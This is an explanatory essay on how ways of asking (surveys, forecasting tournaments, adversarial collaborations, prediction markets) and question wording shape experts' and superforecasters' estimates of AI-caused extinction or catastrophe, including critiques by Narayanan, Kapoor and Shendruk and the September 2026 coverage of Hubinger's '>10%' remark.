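# How the way of asking shapes estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe

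## What is being estimated, and the five ways of asking

An estimate of AI risk, informally called "P(doom)", is a person's probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will kill a large part of humanity, end the species, or permanently take control of its future. AI researchers, forecasters and traders have given widely different estimates. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% with the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate of effectively zero.

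The medians of whole groups (a median has half the group's answers above it and half below) also differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so the disagreement is not just between two outliers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of AI researchers. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports on a project that brought together people who disagreed about the danger, and also gives the results of a forecasting tournament held the year before. The most recent figures below come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to get better forecasts from people. Some of the participants were "superforecasters", generalists with top records on short-range questions.

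| Source | Method and year | People asked | Event caused by AI | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Survey, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
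| Rosenberg and colleagues | Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | People concerned about AI | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Skeptics | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Panel survey, 2026 | AI experts | Over 10% of people dying within five years, if AI progress is slow | 2100 | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Panel survey, 2026 | AI experts | The same, if AI progress is rapid | 2100 | 10% |

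### A probability with no frequency behind it

Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe the way an insurer estimates the chance that a house will burn down this year, by counting houses and fires. An AI catastrophe has never happened, and there is no set of past civilizations that built very capable machines, so nobody can count how many survived. If the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to record it.

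People use other past cases as substitutes. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the concerned participants in the 2023 project as starting from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one appeared, with large mammals as the usual example. The skeptics started from how slowly the world usually changes. These two sets of cases lead to very different numbers, and the past does not settle which set AI belongs to.

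People's estimates are subjective probabilities, which are degrees of belief written as numbers. Someone whose probability is 5%, for example, should regard five cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event occurs. Subjective probabilities still have to follow rules. The chance that an event happens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100%, and a narrow event can never be more likely than a wider event that contains it. Checking estimates against these rules can reveal inconsistency, but it can't show whether a consistent person who says 0.1% should have said 10%.

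We can judge ordinary forecasts by the forecaster's track record. If it rains on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster announced a 70% chance of rain, we have reason to trust the next 70% forecast. But Rosenberg and colleagues note that most of the evidence about human forecasting comes from geopolitical questions that are settled within two years. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in how far they can anticipate rare or unprecedented events.

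If 2100 arrives without an existential catastrophe, that will be only weak evidence about which forecasts were better. A forecaster who said 0.12% had given this outcome a probability of 99.88%, and one who said 20% had given it 80%, a ratio of about 1.25. A judge who had thought both forecasts equally credible should then put the chance that the lower forecast was the better one at roughly 56%.

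### Extinction, catastrophe, existential catastrophe

Three outcomes turn up again and again in these studies, and journalists and advocates often swap one for another.

AI extinction is the death of all or nearly all humans because of AI. How many survivors "nearly all" permits depends on the study.

The Forecasting Research Institute defines an AI catastrophe as an event caused by AI that kills more than one in ten of the world's population within five years. With today's population, that means over 800 million deaths. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a hypothetical great-power war in the 2030s, both nuclear and biological, that kills at least 600 million people, about ten times the toll of the Second World War. A toll of 600 million would still fall below the institute's threshold.

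Existential catastrophe covers extinction and also a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a collapse as one that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Some definitions also include a permanent loss of control to AI, which need not kill anyone. Grace and colleagues used this wider sense when they asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

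Every extinction is also an existential catastrophe, so extinction can't be more probable than existential catastrophe. Extinction would also be a catastrophe, unless humanity dwindled so slowly that no five-year period was bad enough to count. Catastrophe and existential catastrophe overlap, but neither contains the other. A plague that killed a third of humanity, followed by two centuries of rebuilding, would be a catastrophe but not an existential one. A bloodless and permanent handover of power to machines would be existential under the wider definition but would not count as a catastrophe. The rules of probability therefore don't determine which of the two should get the larger number.

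The available figures suggest that no fixed ratio converts estimates for one outcome into estimates for another. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, a ratio of four. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%, a ratio of nearly six. The 2023 participants also gave a probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned group's median was 32%, about one and a half times its figure for existential catastrophe. The skeptics' median was 1%, about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe. The ratios vary because the groups also disagree about how hard it would be for a disaster to kill everyone.

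Estimates depend heavily on how much harm an event must cause to count. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. For a catastrophe by the same year, which would require about 800 million deaths, the panel gave 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Studies also define "catastrophic" differently. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The institute's panel gave between 0.08% and 1% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, depending on the pace of progress. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the MIT definition is much broader. It covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion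 in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms, so a costly enough cyberattack could meet it without killing anyone.

### Five ways of asking

The survey is the cheapest procedure. Organizers list people who meet some criterion, such as having published at a leading AI conference, and send them all the same questions. Respondents answer alone, usually once and quickly. Any payment is normally for taking part, since nobody checks the answers against events. The organizers then summarize the individual answers as a median or a mean. Surveys reach many people, and repeating the same wording shows how opinion changes. The research group AI Impacts, for example, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The results also depend on who replies. Grace and colleagues received responses from 15% of the people they contacted, and Field from 10%.

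A forecasting tournament takes much more work. Participants answer a long list of questions over weeks or months, revise their answers as they learn, and in many tournaments argue in teams. The organizers pay for accuracy. A common scoring formula, the Brier score, gives a forecaster a penalty of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For someone who believes the chance is q, the expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when they state what they believe, so that p equals q. The tournament produces revised probabilities, often with written reasons.

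This formula has two problems when the subject is extinction. First, it barely distinguishes between very low probabilities. If the event does not happen, a forecaster who said 1% receives a penalty of 0.0001 and one who said 0.1% receives 0.000001, so a tenfold disagreement hardly affects their scores. Worse, there is no result to score until 2100, and if the result is extinction, nobody will be left to reward. Karger and colleagues therefore proposed supplementing the usual scores with intersubjective ones. Forecasters on one team predict the median answer of another skilled team, and the organizers can score those predictions within days. The 2022 tournament used a version of this method with 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The hope is that the best way to predict what careful people will say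 is to think carefully about the question. That hope may not be justified, since people can be very good at predicting a shared mistake.

In an adversarial collaboration, the organizers pick participants because they disagree. The group is small and the discussion is long, often with a neutral moderator. Each side has to describe the other's view in terms the other side would accept, and the two then look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind. Any payment is usually for time and effort. The result is two estimates, where a survey would report one, and an account of the disagreement between them. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited skeptics who had put AI extinction below 1%, and concerned participants whom they expected to go above 10%. The gap between the two groups' estimates, 0.12% and 20%, is therefore largely a result of how participants were selected,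 and neither figure is an estimate of what AI experts in general believe.

In a scenario workshop, the organizers write one or more accounts of how AI might develop, and officials, researchers or company staff discuss them, sometimes playing the parts of governments and laboratories. The participants then rank dangers or state probabilities. They hear one another throughout, and nobody is paid according to accuracy. Their estimates are conditional on the scenario, and a vivid scenario can make the events in it seem more likely. In a Delphi panel, experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used this method and had its experts judge each risk twice, once assuming that companies and governments carry on as usual and once assuming that they take cost-effective precautions.

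Anyone the rules admit can join a prediction market without an invitation and buy or sell contracts that pay, say, one dollar if a stated event happens by a stated date. If a contract trades at four cents, a trader who believes the chance is 10% expects to make six cents on each one, and buying pushes the price up. Traders may argue in the comments, but they don't have to explain their trades, and they earn money only by being right or by selling to someone more convinced than they are. The market produces a single price that changes throughout the day, and observers read it as a probability. The price of a contract on human extinction can't be read this way, because no buyer could ever collect.

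### Why two medians do not give the effect of a method

A difference between two rows of the table may not come from the way of asking. The AI researchers' estimate in the survey was 5% and the superforecasters' in the tournament was 0.38%, a thirteenfold gap. The two estimates differ in method, but also in the people asked, the event (the survey's includes disempowerment), the deadline (the survey had none) and the year. Any of these could explain the gap.

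The effect of who is asked can be roughly measured. AI experts and superforecasters gave probabilities for the same event in the same tournament and year, and their medians were 3% and 0.38%, a factor of eight when only the people differed. The year matters too, because events during a study can change people's estimates. During the eight weeks of the 2023 project, just after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of its eleven members had lowered their estimates, and three of those six said the reason was how policymakers and the public were reacting to AI. A reader who saw only the two medians might have attributed the fall to the discussion.

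Similar estimates can also be misleading. The median was 3% among the tournament's AI experts and 5% among the survey's AI researchers, even though the two procedures were very different. The method of asking may have had no effect. The tournament may also have lowered or raised estimates by a large amount, while a different mix of experts and a narrower event happened to cancel most of that effect.

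Researchers can isolate the effect of the method in two ways. They can ask the same people the same question in two formats. This needs few participants, but people remember their first answer and tend to keep the second close to it, so the order has to vary from person to person. Or they can assign people to formats at random, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance. The groups must then be large, because individual answers to these questions span several powers of ten. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of three wordings of the extinction question, and the medians were 5%, 10% and 5%.

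Wordings and answer scales are easy to randomize like this, but whole procedures are not. A fair comparison of a survey with a tournament would require randomly assigning willing experts to a ten-minute survey or a four-month tournament, and keeping the tournament group to the end. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out of the 2022 tournament, against 19% of the superforecasters. With losses like that, a group chosen at random would be reduced to the experts with the most patience for arguing about catastrophe.

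## Four views of what the numbers mean

Without such a comparison, a reader who sees estimates of 3% and 0.38% for the same event can't tell how much of either figure came from the procedure. People have interpreted such estimates in four main ways. Some trust the higher figures because they come from people who know the subject, and some trust the lower ones because they come from people with a record of being right. A third group rejects both, and a fourth uses both as long as each comes with an explanation of how the researchers obtained it.

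### The case for the experts' higher figures

Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on short-range questions about geopolitics and economics. If AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier can follow it, that reputation may not carry over to AI, and it makes more sense to ask those people instead. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described this argument without endorsing it in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

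The blogger Scott Alexander holds a version of this view. He had put the chance of AI extinction at 33%, far above any estimate from the 2022 tournament. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), he looked for a reason to dismiss the results but rejected the convenient ones. The incentives seemed sound to him, and he didn't think the forecasters were foolish, because they did well wherever the past offered guidance. For instance, he used centuries of natural plagues to work out a base rate (how often such events have happened before) of about 20% for the rest of the century. The experts said 8% and the superforecasters 4%, and he thought both answers were reasonable given modern medicine. The serious disagreements were about things that had never happened: global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI catastrophe.

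The experts' defenders would expect this, because forecasters who rely on base rates tend to give a low probability to anything without a precedent, whether or not it is dangerous.

Alexander relies mainly on the account of Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most of the others. McCluskey found that many fellow superforecasters thought recent progress was hype. They remembered 75 years of overblown promises, with human-level AI always about 30 years away, and that the internet had done less for economic growth than its enthusiasts predicted. One thought it was a great mystery how a machine could ever understand causality, until McCluskey pointed him to existing work on the problem. Most such objections went unanswered because the organizers had spread the discussion over 59 questions.

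After reading this, Alexander found the superforecasters' median much easier to discount. But he wants people who reject expert opinion on vaccines to defer to it, so he felt some pressure to defer to experts himself. He ended at 20–25%, which is odd for someone trusting experts, since the tournament's AI experts gave 3%. He trusts worried people's arguments and uses the experts' number mostly as evidence that the superforecasters' number is too low.

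McCluskey's account also counts against the experts. He saw only a small part of the tournament, but he noticed nobody with substantial knowledge of machine learning among the experts he dealt with. As far as he could tell, the organizers had chosen them for their respectable publications on catastrophic risks. Another participant, commenting at Astral Codex Ten, said the general level of discussion was barely above that of a "normal Internet person" and recalled a teammate who believed that humanity could not end unless God decided it.

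Technical ignorance is also only a limited explanation for the disagreement. In a post on the tournament's AI forecasts, Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe a follow-up survey that asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labor, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The gap shrank from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of the disagreement remains even when both groups assume AGI arrives. The remaining disagreement is about whether such systems would turn against people, whether governments would rein them in, and whether the systems could kill everyone. Training in machine learning helps with the first question, but it isn't obvious that it helps with the other two.

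### The case for the superforecasters' lower figures

Getting from present AI to human extinction would take many steps, and people find a story with many steps more convincing than they should. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less probable, since one more thing has to go wrong. People who judge the more detailed story to be more probable are making a mistake that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

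Hadshar and the institute sorted the tournament's arguments into six issues: whether advanced AI comes in time, whether it would have a means of killing everyone, whether it would have a reason to, whether it would emerge suddenly, whether its goals would diverge from human ones, and whether people would hand it power. Suppose all six had to go badly. If each had a 70% chance of doing so given the ones before it, the total probability would be about 12%. At 40% each, it would be 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median. If 40% were right, someone who put each step at 70% would overestimate the total by a factor of about thirty, even though no single estimate was extreme. Multiplying can also make the total too low, because AI need not emerge suddenly to be lethal, and several routes to the same outcome are together more probable than any one of them.

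The tournament counted extinction as a world population below 5,000. Millions of people live in very remote places, and skeptical forecasters also doubted that an AI would have much reason to spend resources hunting them down.

Expert estimates may also reflect who becomes an expert on AI risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out that people often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and that their colleagues then reinforce this belief. They add that a high P(doom) has become a way for people who work on AI safety to show commitment. The tournament organizers found that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing concern about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

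Selection also affected the superforecasters. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three of them declined to take part because they thought the risks too small to be worth their time, so those who did take part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. He also suggested that the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the dangers to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Both effects would make the published medians misleading, and the true median for the experts' profession could be higher or lower.

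The most interesting evidence on this side is that neither group moved the other much after four months of argument, even with rewards for sharing the best arguments. Karger and colleagues, in their 2025 article on the tournament, find this puzzling if participants were Bayesians, people who shift a probability by the right amount for each new piece of evidence. They find it less puzzling if participants were ordinary reasoners who looked for confirmation of their views, and did so more when the facts were less likely to embarrass them. Two findings fit that account. The strongest proponents of AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

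This argument is better than speculation about motives because it rests on a pattern in the data, but it doesn't show that the lower figures are right. Someone who sincerely believes that the danger will come from the machines of 2050 would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The overestimation is harder to explain, but people with correct opinions can also overestimate how many others share them. The skeptics were also just as unlikely to be embarrassed by their own forecasts for 2100.

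Defenders of the lower figures make only a conditional case for their accuracy. Hadshar and the institute write that participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of the danger. They would give those estimates more weight if people with that skill also forecast more accurately over decades, which nobody has established. The superforecasters' advantage in this skill came from predicting the answers of other superforecasters, who form a small community and talk to each other often. On the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

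### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using either

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using forecasts of extinction in public policy, though not to making them as an academic exercise. They start from the principle that a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, an official who wants to stop companies from openly releasing AI models owes an explanation to everyone who would be worse off, and citing a forecaster's estimate of 10% does not provide one. They then argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a skeptic, and that none of them works for extinction.

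One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases, as insurers do, using a set of similar cases called a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, but for car insurance a different choice might shift the answer by only 20% or so. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

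Another way to estimate the probability is to deduce it from a tested theory. This can work even for an event nobody has witnessed, such as a large asteroid impact. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and they can use the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often large ones occur. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and end agriculture. No comparable theory links progress in AI to human deaths. Some researchers have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computation a human-level AI would need, but even a correct estimate would not establish whether people could control such an AI.

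That leaves the forecaster's judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor take their evidence from the 2022 tournament, which they regard as the best exercise of its kind. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction ran from 0.25% to 12%, and three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. The written reasons contained few quantitative models and a lot of speculation that anyone could come up with, such as that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

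People often accept unexplained judgments from someone with a good record. To show why that fails for very small probabilities, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they are asked about. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. How many forecasts would it take before F had a 95% chance of scoring better than G?

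G's floor, ε, is 0.01 here, and it matters for only a fraction ε of the events. Under the Brier score, it worsens G's score by about ε² on each of those events, so F's average advantage is of the order of ε³, or one millionth. Luck moves an average over N events by about √(0.1/N), so N has to be of the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, before luck becomes smaller than the advantage. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes forecasters according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, N has to be of the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million.

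These enormous numbers depend on F and G answering different questions, but a tournament organizer can give them the same ones. Most of the luck then affects both equally and cancels out, so roughly a hundred thousand questions are enough under either score. If the organizer asks only about events whose true chance is below 1%, roughly a thousand are enough, which would make the test large but feasible. It could show who exaggerates small chances of familiar events, such as death by lightning, but not whether the same people exaggerate the chance of AI extinction, because lightning may be a poor guide to AI. So the argument from track records again rests on the missing reference class, and in that form it is hard to answer.

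Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are too high, partly because of who becomes an expert and partly because of how forecasts are scored. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 0% for something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. They conclude that an unsure forecaster will report the upper end of the range to be safe. The scoring argument is weaker. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should bet as though it were about 5%, and that answer also gives the best expected score, so a figure near the top of a very wide range need not be an exaggeration.

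Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the danger, because they think people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. A reader replied below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, the two cannot be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase it. They want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high.

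Another reader raised the problem that even a perfect forecaster would struggle to define a baseline for AI risk. Officials need to know how much a policy would reduce the risk, which requires knowing the risk without the policy. That baseline is simple for asteroids, which arrive whatever people do. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable as part of making it sell, so it is hard to define "no precautions". People who give only a P(doom) don't specify which precautions they assumed.

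### The 10% figure of September 2026

Two years later, the general news covered the argument. On September 8, 2026, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, resigned and warned that superintelligence endangers human lives. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, then wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

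Within about a week, writers had turned that sentence into several different forecasts. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped "more than" from the headline and reported that Hubinger considered current risks low and that the 10% applied without proper safeguards. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept "more than" but had no date in the headline. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but then gave the deadline as 2030. Changing the date matters a great deal because, if a 10% risk were spread evenly over the decade, only about 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030, and someone who thinks current risks are low would expect less than that by then.

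Other well-known researchers supported the warning. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano's statement is part of the case for trusting people close to the technology, but it can't confirm the 10% because it concerns a different event from Hubinger's and gives no number.

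Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected figures from other prominent people, who do not all mean the same event by "doom". The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had recently given 10–20%, but in the same interview he called any such estimate a wild guess and a gut feeling. Yann LeCun also considers every figure a wild guess, but judges the danger far smaller than that of nuclear war. Their disagreement about the danger suggests that dismissing P(doom) estimates is not a sign of optimism about AI.

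In the sharpest attack, the data journalist Amanda Shendruk calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that an aviation safety figure rests on a century of flights, whereas readers have to take Hubinger's figure on his reputation because there is no method behind it. In her view, averaging many such numbers only produces another baseless number, and a better procedure wouldn't help because there is nothing to put into it. She goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor by suggesting a motive for talk of extinction, which is that it draws attention away from the harms AI already causes and from whoever profits by them. Her examples of these harms are a child struck by a self-driving car and an 86-year-old woman whom scammers cheated out of nearly $1 million with deepfakes.

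Shendruk is right that the percent sign makes Hubinger's belief look more precise than it is. Some of her other points are weak. She observes that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong, but nobody would be alive to observe a correct prediction. Her argument about distraction concerns what newspapers should cover, and it would be no stronger or weaker if the true probability were 50%. Her claim that experts guess no better than anyone else is also hard to reconcile with the later results of the 2022 tournament, in which both experts and superforecasters clearly outperformed educated members of the public on short-range questions, though those questions were far easier than ones about extinction.

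### Keeping the numbers, with the method attached

Ezra Karger organizes forecasting tournaments but agrees with some of this criticism. He told Rodriguez and Harris that nobody knows whether the truth lies between the experts' figure and the superforecasters'. Both figures could be too high, because people may be unable to tell 1% from one in a million or one in a billion. They could also be too low, if the most worried experts did not take part. In 2022, Karger and colleagues wrote that forecasting tournaments are "misaligned with the goal" of producing useful forecasts of existential risk.

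Karger publishes the numbers anyway because people who make decisions already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them. Speakers at a congressional hearing on AI assume that the risk is large enough to matter, but hardly anyone gives the probability they are starting from. If a figure is published, people who disagree have a specific claim to reject. Karger, who also works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares publishing these numbers to the surveys that have tracked professional forecasters' expectations of inflation and growth since the 1960s.

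For this to work, each estimate has to be reported with the procedure that produced it, as Karger's favorite result shows. Members of the public who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 2% lowered it to one in 30 million after the researchers showed them a list of familiar low-probability events. When Rodriguez asked whether that made him pessimistic about the whole enterprise, Karger conceded that a pessimist would throw out all the numbers. He prefers to treat the format as another source of uncertainty and to widen the range in any calculation that uses the estimates. He and Pavel Atanasov have also begun testing different formats on events whose frequency is known, such as deaths from lightning. If one format makes people's estimates of those events more accurate, researchers would have a reason to use it for AI.

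AI Impacts takes a similar approach by randomizing the wording of its questions, which lets readers see some of the wording's effects. Grace and colleagues also warn that AI researchers do not appear to be accurate forecasters across the range of questions in the survey. Shendruk quotes that warning as an admission of defeat, but someone who shares Karger's view would say that every estimate should come with such a warning.

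Even a full description of both formats doesn't tell anyone which of the public's two answers to use, and they differ by a factor of 600,000. Karger recommends checking whether a decision comes out the same at 0.3% and at 3%. That is sensible, but he also says the truth may lie outside that range, so a decision that passes the check may not hold at the true probability. Narayanan and Kapoor add that published medians become anchors. Future participants who are paid to predict one another's answers may start from the last tournament's result, and the estimates would then converge without anyone having learned more about the risk.

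These critics are closer to Karger than the titles of their essays suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the tournament for its openness and want every forecast to come with its reasons. They disagree with Karger about whether an official may then act on the forecast.

### What evidence could settle

Much of the disagreement is about values, such as who should carry the burden of proof, but several points are factual, and researchers could investigate them.

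- Does skill carry over from ordinary questions to rare ones? A large set of questions about events with small, known probabilities would show whether superforecasters judge them better than experts do. If they don't, the case for the lower figures loses much of its force.
- Would the experts' median stay at 3% if the experts were a random sample of people who build AI systems? Persistent follow-up of those who ignore the first invitation would help to separate what experts know from who volunteers.
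- Do lists of comparison events and a scale in odds move experts and superforecasters as far as they moved the public? A shift of even a hundredfold would favor Narayanan and Kapoor, while a small one would suggest that people who have thought about the subject hold steadier beliefs.
- When people judge the story one step at a time, do their totals fall, and do they become more accurate on questions that have known answers? Both would have to happen before anyone could blame the higher figures on the persuasiveness of long stories.
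- Was the tournament's discussion simply too thin? McCluskey thinks it should have concentrated on a few central disputes. Karger doubts that more time would have helped, since the participants in the 2023 project spent 50 to 100 hours on AI alone and barely converged.
- How far do the two sides disagree about what to do? Karger suspects that people whose estimates differ tenfold might support many of the same policies, such as making AI companies liable for harm. In the tournament's surveys, both groups gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000 among the various risks.

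## Surveys of AI researchers: wording, time frame and who replies

A survey that takes about 15 minutes can reach researchers who would never join a four-month tournament, including many who have hardly thought about the subject. Many claims about what AI researchers in general believe come from the AI Impacts surveys.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round, which went to 1,634 researchers who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. In 2022 the organizers invited a random half of the authors at the same two conferences (NIPS was by then renamed NeurIPS). In 2023 they invited everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading venues the year before. They first offered $50 to a twentieth of the list and nothing to another twentieth. The group offered money replied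 much more often, so the organizers extended the offer to everyone. A fourth round followed in 2024, and in October 2025 AI Impacts described its results as "coming soon".

| Round | Authors invited | Replies | Response rate | Median for an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two conferences | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | Half of the authors at the same two | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | Six venues | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |

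The last column comes from a question asked in all three rounds. It asks respondents to suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"), and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Researchers' opinions changed even though the median was 5% three times in a row. Grace and colleagues report that between 2022 and 2023 the mean for the worst outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median probably stayed the same because 5% is such a common answer. In 2023 a fifth of respondents gave at least 5% but less than 10%, so opinion on either side could shift a good deal without changing the median.

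### Four questions about one danger

In 2023 each respondent also received one of the three questions about extinction or disempowerment, assigned at random. The questions differed in the cause they named and in whether they included a time limit.

| What the question asks about | Replies | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" causing the event | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the event | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
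| "Future AI advances" causing the event "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| An "extremely bad" outcome, one of five that must add up to 100% | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

Loss of control is only one way in which advances in AI could end or disempower humanity; a war fought with weapons that AI helped to design is another. A catastrophe through loss of control therefore can't be more probable than one from any cause, yet researchers' mean estimate for it was higher. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large (about 2.7 standard errors), and the 2022 round had the same reversal, with means of 20.5% for the loss-of-control question and 15.7% for the general one. Naming a mechanism probably triggered the conjunction fallacy. Some respondents may instead have estimated the risk on the assumption that humans had already lost control.

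Adding a 100-year deadline to the question made little difference. The mean estimate was 14.4% with the deadline and 16.2% without it. Taken literally, these means imply that researchers place almost nine tenths of the total risk from AI in the next century. They may believe this, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline. The difference is also small enough that it could be due entirely to chance.

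The low mean for the five-outcome question is harder to explain away, because the same people answered it and one of the direct questions. Extinction surely counts as an extremely bad outcome, and the question also assumes that very capable machines exist, so its figure should be at least as high as the others. The most likely reason is the format. Someone who has to make five numbers add up to 100 has less left for the worst outcome after giving a fair share to the good and neutral ones. A respondent who thinks some kinds of permanent disempowerment would be tolerable could give a lower figure here without contradicting themselves, but nearly halving the mean would take many such respondents.

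AI Impacts emphasizes that the median was at least 5% on all four questions and concludes that the finding is robust to wording. That is fair for the median, but the means differ by a factor of two, and the share of researchers giving at least 10% ranges from 38% to 51%. All four questions also ask for a percentage, so comparing them can't show whether asking for a percentage raises the answers.

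### The same machines, decades apart

Wording had much larger effects on AI researchers' forecasts of when machines will reach a given ability, which they should be better able to judge. The surveys contain two examples of what psychologists call a framing effect, where wording or format changes people's answers although the question is logically the same.

Some surveys of AI researchers ask about dates in two formats. Let F(t) be the probability that machines reach some milestone within t years. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents say in how many years F(t) will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they estimate F(t) for given values of t, which are 10, 20 and 40 for high-level machine intelligence. Either way, each respondent gives three points on one rising curve. The organizers fit a smooth curve through each person's three points, average the curves, and find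 the year in which the average reaches 50%.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the forecast from the fixed-probabilities group reached 50% after 17 years, while the forecast from the fixed-years group took 34. Nobody can believe both, because the first implies a probability above 50% at 20 years and the second implies one below 50%. Since the survey assigned the formats at random to large groups, the two groups must have started with much the same beliefs. Some of the gap could come from the curve-fitting, because the two formats supply different points on the curve. But the fixed-years format has produced later dates in every round, and in 2016 Grace and colleagues found that the format affected answers to all of their forecasting questions.

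Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the organizers give them equal weight. The published 2023 forecast, a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, therefore falls between the quite different answers of two groups.

The other framing effect came from asking about tasks or occupations. Most respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. A smaller group, chosen at random, estimated the same for every *occupation*. In 2016 the tasks group gave a 50% chance of this happening within 45 years, and the occupations group within 122 years. The gap persisted in later rounds. The 50% dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations in the 2022 survey, and 2047 and 2116 in the 2023 survey.

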